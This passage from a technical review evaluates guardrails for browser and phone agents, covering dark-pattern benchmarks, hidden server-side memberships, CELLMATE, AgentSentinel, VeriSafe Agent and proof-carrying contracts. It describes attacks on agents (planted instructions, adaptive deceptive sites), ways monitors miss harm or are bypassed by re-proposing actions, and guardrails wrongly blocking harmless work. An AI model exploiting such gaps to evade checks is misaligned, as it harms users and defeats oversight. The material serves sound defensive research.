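More than half of the cases hardly test the defences, because the agent rarely fell for a pop-up or banner. The donation trick is the clearest evidence that Veer works, since it is common and Veer stopped it every time.

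Even a perfect guardrail could safely complete only 71.4% of the full WebDecept set, because two of its seven scenarios, the redirected link and the changed price, also leave no safe way to finish. On the 225 cases in the other five scenarios, Veer safely completes 129 (57.3%), compared with 40.0% without a defence and 54.2% with SafePred.

Shi and colleagues treat stopping as a correct response when the total is wrong, but safe task completion is scored as zero whether the agent stops correctly, makes a harmful purchase or gets lost. A tester can score these cases separately and pass the agent only if it didn't place the order because the total was wrong. Veer avoided harm in 89 of the 90 cases without a safe path, but Yang and colleagues don't report how many of those runs ended in a deliberate stop.

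The comparison with other defences has further weaknesses. Yang and colleagues adapted all six rivals to the two benchmarks themselves. They say they changed only what was needed to connect each defence to the test sites, but the original developers might have configured their systems better. DUDE-S2, for example, includes only the second stage of its original design. Veer also had its eight extra browser actions per run, which most of the rivals cannot use.

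Veer's results appear to come from one run per case and defence. Agents often behave differently when they repeat a task, and a single run can't show how much. Ersoy and colleagues ran each case three times. No independent replication of Veer's results is known.

### The pop-up that defeated every defence

The news-site condition called "Confusion" defeated all seven defences in all three of its cases, even though the evidence was available. According to Ersoy and colleagues, the site displays a pop-up with a Continue button and a checkbox whose label begins "Do not check this box if you wish to be contacted via email". The agent has to tick the box before it clicks Continue, or the user will get marketing emails.

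The page therefore contains everything needed for the right decision. The model most likely misread the double negative, and Veer used the same model as the agent. Alternatively, Veer may have detected the problem but failed to correct it, because its corrections mostly switch things off and here the agent has to tick a box. A scoring rule that records harm even when the agent ticks the box would produce the same result.

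A tester could tell these explanations apart by checking Veer's verdict on the Continue button. If Veer classified the click as authorised, it misread the page. Otherwise, the error came later, in the correction or the scoring.

These cases account for three of Veer's four harmful outcomes in the single-pattern test. The same pop-up appears in eight of the 68 cases with several patterns, so it could explain up to eight of Veer's ten harmful outcomes there. Fixing this one kind of misreading might remove most of the remaining harm, at least on this benchmark.

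### Testing the hidden-state limit

None of these benchmarks tests what happens when the page doesn't show the fact the guardrail needs. TrickyArena's patterns all work through something on the page. WebDecept changes the page the agent sees, not the shop's server, and DECEPTICON requires every dark pattern to be avoidable. A guardrail could therefore score perfectly on all three and still fail the customer with the hidden membership.

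A tester can measure this directly by building pairs of sites that look identical but require opposite verdicts. DECEPTICON's clean versions don't serve this purpose, because they differ visibly from the deceptive ones. For the laptop shop, the tester could build three versions:

| Version | What the browser shows | What Checkout does | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Laptop in the cart | Buys the laptop | Release |
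| B | The same as A | Buys the laptop and starts a paid membership | Refuse |
| C | The same as A, with a notice about the membership | Buys the laptop and starts a paid membership | Refuse |

Versions A and B form the pair, and version C tests whether the guardrail can refuse when the browser shows evidence that it should. If the guardrail allows Checkout in all three versions, it has a fault that its developer can fix. If it fails only in B, it has reached the limit of what a guardrail can detect from the browser alone.

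The two sites in a pair have to match in everything the guardrail can inspect, including the account pages and the terms, because it may search them before it decides. The tester should record everything each site sends to the browser and compare the recordings. Small differences, such as a slower page load on one site or a customer number that is always even in version B, can reveal which version is being shown. The tester should also clear the guardrail's memory between runs and present the versions in random order.

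Because the guardrail cannot distinguish A from B, it releases Checkout with the same probability *r* on both. It is right with probability *r* on A and 1 − *r* on B, so on average it gets one item in each pair right.

If a benchmark has *n* items and *k* of these pairs, the highest accuracy a guardrail can expect is

(*n* − *k*) / *n*.

If a benchmark of 100 items contains 10 pairs, a guardrail will on average get 10 of the 20 paired items right and at most all 80 of the others, so its expected score is at most 90%. A guardrail that scores 88% has probably judged about 78 of the 80 unpaired items correctly. On a benchmark without pairs, the same score would mean 12 mistakes that a better guardrail could have avoided.

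Testers can also use the pairs to detect a faulty test. A guardrail gets both items in a pair right with probability *r*(1 − *r*), which is at most a quarter, so the chance of getting both right in six or more of ten pairs is at most about 2%. If a guardrail does this, the tester should look for a leak before crediting the guardrail.

A benchmark should report how many of its items are *decidable*, meaning that the observations the guardrail is permitted are enough to determine the correct verdict. It helps to separate items the guardrail can decide using the current page from items that require it to open another page first. For undecidable items, it is useful to report how often the guardrail releases the action, since this shows how it handles risks it cannot observe.

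An item may be decidable for one guardrail but not another, depending on what each receives. In WebDecept, the redirected link looks normal in the screenshot, but the accessibility tree shows its real destination. A guardrail that reads the tree can therefore detect the redirect before the click, while one that receives only screenshots can't. As a result, the highest achievable score on the same benchmark can differ between guardrails.

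The ceiling depends on how many pairs the tester includes, so it isn't an estimate of how common hidden memberships are on real sites. If one shop in 1,000 had a hidden membership, a guardrail that released every cart that looked clean would almost always be right, but it would still fail every affected customer.

### Needless blocking, delay and cost

All 471 cases from Yang and colleagues contain at least one dark pattern, so they don't show how Veer behaves on a website without any. A tester should also run the guardrail on clean sites and measure how many tasks fail that would otherwise succeed. DECEPTICON's clean versions would work for this, because the agents complete nearly all of them unaided.

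Even rare guardrail mistakes add up over a run. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and the errors are independent, a run of 20 harmless actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block. Some agents will find another way to continue, so the tester should count both the wrongful blocks and the tasks that fail because of them.

The guardrail may also "correct" something the user wanted. To test for this, the tester can keep the page the same and change the instruction. If the user asks for "this laptop with the two-year warranty", the warranty should stay in the cart. A guardrail that removes it is rejecting warranties in general instead of checking what the user authorised.

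Yang and colleagues list Veer's limits on steps and retries but give no figures for delay or token use, which both affect whether anyone would use a guardrail. A three-second check on each action adds a minute to a 20-action run. Testers should report the slowest runs as well as the average, which can hide the longest delays. Those delays are likely to come when the guardrail investigates or corrects a page.

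Asking questions also burdens the user. A guardrail could score well by asking about every purchase, especially if a simulated user in the test always answers correctly. Reporting the number of questions alongside safe task completion would show this.

### Unfamiliar sites and authors who adapt

A guardrail may score well on a benchmark because its developers knew the benchmark while building it. Veer's example of a multi-step correction, a settings page with two switches, closely resembles a TrickyArena pattern on the health portal. Yang and colleagues don't say that they designed Veer around the benchmark, and such settings pages are common. But results on sites that someone else built after Veer was finished would be more convincing.

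A guardrail should be tested on whole websites that were not in its training data, not just on new pages. If a developer trains on five versions of TrickyArena's membership pop-up and tests on the other four, the test problems will be nearly the same as the training ones. Preferably, the kinds of website should be new too, because the fine-tuned WebGuard model missed far more high-risk actions on new kinds of site than on new sites of a familiar kind.

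Real site authors can also change their pages in response to a guardrail. If many shoppers use one that removes warranties, a shop may rename the warranty a "setup bundle" or spread its terms over ten pages, so that the guardrail runs out of actions before it has read them all. A fixed benchmark can't measure this because its pages stay the same.

DECEPTICON's method of generating sites suggests a way to test a guardrail. After a language model created a dark pattern, an agent attempted the task, and the model used the result to make the pattern harder to avoid. Cuvin and colleagues did this only once per site so that the patterns wouldn't become too specific to that agent. A tester could run the agent with the guardrail and let the model revise the pattern for, say, 20 rounds. Plotting the harmful-outcome rate against the number of rounds would show how quickly the protection weakens.

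This test needs rules about what the site's author may change. People should check that the task is still possible and that the page still contains enough evidence for the right verdict. Otherwise, the author can win by moving the membership entirely to the server, where no browser-only guardrail can detect it.

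## Obtaining information the page does not give

If a shop keeps the terms of a membership on its server, a guardrail has to look beyond the page to find them. Without the shop's help, it can read the messages the browser sends or monitor the computer the browser runs on. To get more information, it needs the shop's developer to expose facts about the application, or the shop to commit to what an action will do.

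### Reading the browser's requests

When an agent places an order, the browser normally sends the shop's server an HTTP request, a structured message with an address, a method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit it) and often some data. A guardrail that reads the request can see exactly what the browser is submitting. If the warranty switch looks off but the accessibility tree lists it as on, the request may show which is correct. The request also includes any last-moment change by a script, because the guardrail checks it after the browser has put it together.

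A request can be hard to interpret, though. A field such as "opt7=1" might add a warranty or choose a delivery slot. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an *agent sitemap*, a list that matches a site's requests to meaningful actions such as "view cart" or "place order". The paper's Chrome extension, also called CELLMATE, checks each request against policies that allow these actions, deny them or allow them under a condition.

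Suppose a user asks an agent to check out their Amazon cart if the total is at most $50. CELLMATE handles the order as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model picks the smallest set of ready-made policies that allows the task. One lets the agent view the cart, and another lets it place an order up to a maximum, which the model sets to $50. The user confirms both.
2. When the agent reaches the checkout page, the extension reads the total from the page and stores it. The order request doesn't include the total, and the browser discards the page before it sends the request.
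3. The agent clicks the button that places the order. The extension intercepts the request, and the sitemap identifies it as "place order".
4. The policy compares the stored total with $50. The extension lets the request through if the total is $43 and blocks it if the total is $62.

The total still comes from the page, so CELLMATE has no better evidence of it than a browser-only guardrail. In the laptop shop, a $900 limit would also allow the $878 order that includes the warranty. CELLMATE would catch the warranty only if the sitemap identified the items in the order and a policy compared them with the user's instruction.

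CELLMATE can also count requests. With only a $50 limit per order, an agent could place two $49 orders, so a policy can also limit it to one order. After the payment error on the $200 monitor, the same kind of rule would stop the agent from paying twice, but it would also block a second attempt if the first payment had failed.

Meng and colleagues tested whether three language models choose the right policies for 209 shopping, travel and programming tasks. The models chose exactly the right set in 94% to 100% of the tasks in each category. For 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, they got everything right in 81% to 97%. In one error, a model confused adding a sofa to a wishlist with adding it to a cart.

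They then tested CELLMATE's blocking on GitLab, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The user's task was to comment on or upvote a reported issue. Scripts carried out 12 attacks directly, as if an attacker had taken full control of the agent. CELLMATE blocked all 12, including some that would have deleted projects or given the attacker access to them.

Every attack needed an action that the user's task didn't require, which is the easiest case for this kind of system. CELLMATE doesn't check how the agent uses an action the policy permits, such as what it writes in a comment. It wouldn't catch the unwanted warranty either, because the user did ask the agent to place an order.

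The extension added 7.25% to the time taken by a series of 11 page visits on GitLab when the sitemap had 100 entries, and 15% when it had 300. The 15% increase took the total from 13.9 to 16.0 seconds, a small delay compared with the time a language model takes to choose each action.

Writing and maintaining the sitemaps is a larger burden. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab actions, using the site's public source code. They expect site owners to write most sitemaps, but trusted outsiders could also do it, much as volunteers maintain the lists that ad blockers use. Whoever writes a sitemap has to update it when the site changes its requests. CELLMATE also can't check WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates and often encode in their own formats.

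Even a perfectly translated request does not show everything the server will do in response. The two customers with identical $829 carts can send identical Checkout requests, and the server then enrols only one of them in the membership. A guardrail could check the server's earlier replies for any clues, such as a "membership pending" field that the page never displays, but a shop does not have to send such fields.

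### Monitoring the computer

A guardrail can also monitor what the agent does to the user's computer. *AgentSentinel* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places 16 probes in the operating system to record when programs start or stop, when they open, delete or rename files, and when they connect to other computers. If an operation looks sensitive, AgentSentinel pauses the program. Fixed rules settle the simple cases, and a language model examines the rest using the user's task and the recorded events. AgentSentinel then either lets the program continue or ends it.

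Operating-system traces reveal effects that a command or a click doesn't show. In one test, the agent used an unfamiliar tool to view a file. The command looked harmless, but the tool tried to run each of its inputs as a program. The trace showed this, but a guardrail that read only the command could easily miss it.

Hu and colleagues tested AgentSentinel on 60 attack scenarios with four language models. It defended successfully against an average of 79.6% of the attacks, ranging from 61.7% with GPT-4-Turbo to 96.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without the system traces, the average fell to 29.2%, so the traces provided most of the protection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better with or without the traces.

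AgentSentinel wrongly blocked harmless operations in 10.8% of cases, often when the agent tried to install software it needed, and missed attacks in 4.2%. It also limits the time it spends checking each program. Once that time runs out, it continues to record the program's actions but no longer stops them.

For a browser agent, traces like these could show that a "Download invoice" button saved a program, or that the browser opened a private file to upload it. The user or their employer has to install the monitoring, but the website doesn't have to do anything.

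The traces contain very little information about an online order, because the shop processes it on its own computers. The network probes record which computers a program connects to and their domain names. They would record a connection to the same shop whether or not the order included the warranty. Probes on the shop's server could record more, but only the shop could install them.

### State supplied by the developer

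An app's developer knows which facts matter and where the program stores them. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, a guardrail for phone apps that uses this knowledge. The developer lists the relevant variables, such as a restaurant's name or a reservation time, and adds code that reports, before a button takes effect, how it will change them. Lee and colleagues estimate that each group of variables takes five to ten lines of code.

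In their main example, the user asks the agent to reserve restaurant R before 7 pm and to do nothing if no table is available. A language model translates this into three rules:

| Conditions | Permitted result |
|---|---|
| The restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00 and a table is available | Reserve |
| The agent has made the reservation and the app reports success | Done |
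| The restaurant is R, the date is today, the time is before 19:00 and no table is available | Done |

The agent first searches for a restaurant. When it presses the search button, the developer's code sends the name in the search box to VeriSafe Agent, which compares it with R. If the agent entered S, it gets a warning. Next, the agent chooses 18:00 today, and the app reports that a table is available. All the conditions in the first rule now hold, so the agent may press Reserve. If it had chosen 19:30, VeriSafe Agent would have blocked the button and reported which condition failed.

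A condition counts as false if the app hasn't yet reported the variable it depends on. The agent therefore can't reserve a table before checking availability, and it can't end the task by claiming the restaurant is full if it never checked.

The strict check applies only when the agent itself marks an action as critical. If the agent fails to mark Reserve as critical, VeriSafe Agent may only give a warning, which the agent can override by proposing the action again. A developer could fix this by marking the critical buttons in the app's code.

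Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe Agent on 300 instructions for 18 apps. The recorded actions matched the instruction in half of the cases, and in the rest the researchers had changed a detail of the instruction so that the actions no longer matched. VeriSafe Agent classified 94.3% of the cases correctly. When it started with a stored list of relevant conditions, it classified 98.3% correctly, with four false alarms and one missed error.

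The feedback also helped the agent, which completed 10 of 25 harder tasks without VeriSafe Agent, 19 with it, and 23 when the stored list was available.

No app developer took part in these tests. Lee and colleagues didn't have the apps' source code, so they labelled the screens by hand with the variables and the changes each action would cause. The results show that logical checks work well when given accurate facts, but not whether developers would supply those facts. Because the facts came from the screens, the tests also don't show how much a guardrail would gain from facts the screens leave out.

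In the laptop shop, the developer could expose a variable that lists every commitment Checkout will create, including a membership based on old consent. This would let the guardrail distinguish the two customers. The guardrail would still miss anything the developer left out and any change on the server after the app reported the variable.

### When a site declares what its actions do

A site can also describe the actions it supports for every agent that visits. WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, would let a web page offer functions that an agent can call, each with a name, a description and a list of inputs. The agent could call a function such as "place order" instead of finding and clicking a button. OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app can already use functions that a website offers, but a guardrail can't rely on an unfamiliar shop to offer them.

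WebMCP takes its name from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Meng and colleagues say a shop could use MCP to let agents search for and buy products, but they expected adoption to be slow because it would require large changes to the web. They note that it took about two decades for most websites to adopt TLS, the standard that encrypts web traffic.

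A function called "place order" makes the agent's request clearer but doesn't guarantee what the server will do. The shop would also have to declare the function's effects to reveal the hidden membership, for example "charges $829 and starts no subscription". The declaration might be false because the shop is dishonest, or because a developer changed the server and forgot to update it.

A declaration distinguishes the two customers only if the shop declares different effects for them. Suppose 2% of shops start a hidden membership at Checkout. If half of those shops declare it, about 1% of the shops that declare no membership still start one. If they all falsely declare that there is none, the risk remains at 2%.

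If a shop declares that Checkout starts a membership, the guardrail has good reason to block the click, since the shop gains little by inventing one. A declaration that there is no membership is less useful because it depends on the shop's honesty. A cautious guardrail can therefore treat declarations as additional reasons to refuse a click, but not as permission to allow one. If a declaration is false, a saved copy may also help the user get a refund.

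The same problem affects sitemaps and policies. Meng and colleagues assume that the people who write them are trustworthy. Their system protects users from strangers who post harmful instructions on an honest site, but not from a dishonest shop, which could write a sitemap that translates "buy laptop and warranty" as "buy laptop".

### Contracts that check every call

The user and the shop could instead agree on limits that a program enforces. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent must prove that each tool call respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock determines what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct.

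Let *v* be what the agent can see, and View(*s*) what it would see in state *s*. Let *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* respects the contract. For each tool, a model lists the states that a call might lead to, including states that occur while the call is running. The Airlock admits a call only if the agent proves the following for every state *s* in which the contract is active, View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) holds:

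- The model lists at least one state that the call could lead to from *s*.
- *C*(*s*′) holds for every state *s*′ that the model lists.

The first condition prevents a call from passing just because the model doesn't cover it. The second is much like the rule for the most permissive sound guard, which releases an action only if it is acceptable in every state that fits the observation.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7, and may send the passport only to the consulate. The ratings come from a language model that both sides have agreed on.

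The agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking respects the contract, and the Airlock rejects it. The Belvedere then gets a rating of 5. The agent asks for another rating, but the Airlock keeps the first one. The agent then tries the Aurora, which gets an 8, and books it for €900. Later, the agent receives a message with instructions to send the passport to an unknown address, and the Airlock rejects that too.

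Suppose a second booking costs €1,000, and the hotel may add a fee of up to €150 that the agent can't see. The total would be between €1,900 and €2,050. The agent can't prove that it stays within €2,000, so the Airlock rejects the booking, even if this hotel charges no fee. If the booking tool limits the charge to €1,000 including fees, the agent can easily prove that the total won't exceed €1,900 without knowing the fee.

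The state may change while the agent prepares its proof, so the proof must also cover the changes that the models allow during a limited number of the Airlock's control steps. If the Airlock exceeds that limit before it can make the call, the agent must submit a new request.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds throughout, even with a malicious agent, as long as the models cover everything the tools can do, the Airlock's records match the real world, and the agent cannot act outside the Airlock. An agent that can click freely in an ordinary browser doesn't meet the last condition.

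The assumption about the models is the hard one to meet for the laptop shop. If the model of Checkout includes a possible hidden membership, the agent can't prove that the click is acceptable. If the model omits it, the agent can produce a valid proof even though the shop can still start the membership. The shop would have to offer an order tool that can't start a membership, and take responsibility for describing the tool correctly.

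The Airlock can run on anyone's server, not just the shop's, and both sides can verify which software it is running. But if the shop makes its own decisions about charges and memberships, the Airlock can't control them. The shop's server would have to enforce the limits itself, for example by accepting the order only if it contains one laptop, costs at most $829 and starts no membership. The user would still have to trust the server to follow that rule.

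### Comparing the kinds of access

| Kind of access | What becomes visible or certain | Who has to do the work | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network requests | The data the browser sends | The guardrail's developer, and someone who writes the sitemap | What the server will do with the request |
| Operating-system traces | Programs, files and connections on the user's computer | The guardrail's developer, and whoever manages the computer | Everything that happens on the shop's server |
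| Developer-supplied state | The variables that the developer exposes | The developer of the app or site | Facts the developer omits or reports wrongly |
| Declared effects | The effects that the site admits | The site's owner | Effects the site omits or misstates |
| Enforced contract | Limits that hold in every state the models cover | The user, the shop and the providers of the tools | Effects that the models leave out |

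Only the methods in the last three rows deal reliably with the hidden membership, and all three need the shop's cooperation. A shop that profits from hidden memberships has little reason to expose them, declare them or accept a contract that rules them out, so the sites that most need checking may be the least likely to help.

Meng and colleagues argue that site owners want to protect their users and already publish similar information, such as rules about which scripts a page may run. This is a good argument when the danger comes from someone else, but it doesn't work when the site owner profits from the harm. If a stranger plants instructions in a product review, or the agent orders the wrong laptop, an honest shop loses money and customers too, so it has a reason to write a sitemap. A shop that doesn't want agents at all, as Resy apparently doesn't, may not bother.

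Outsiders can place test orders, work out what the requests mean and publish a sitemap without the shop's permission. They may discover a membership that starts with every order, but test orders from new accounts won't reveal one that depends on a consent only some customers gave years ago.

If most honest shops cooperate, refusing becomes a warning sign. Suppose ten of 1,000 shops have hidden memberships and none of those ten cooperates. If 450 of the other 990 cooperate, ten of the 550 uncooperative shops (1.8%) have a hidden membership. If 900 cooperate, the share rises to ten of 100 (10%). A guardrail could then reasonably ask the user before the agent buys from an uncooperative shop, even though 90% of these shops have no hidden membership. Refusing is no longer a warning sign if dishonest shops can easily pretend to cooperate, for example by publishing false declarations.

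The user can also get help from a company with no stake in the shop's profits. If a bank issues a card number that works for only one payment of up to $829, the shop can't use it to collect membership fees later. The shop may still claim that the user owes the fees, but it would have to ask for them openly.
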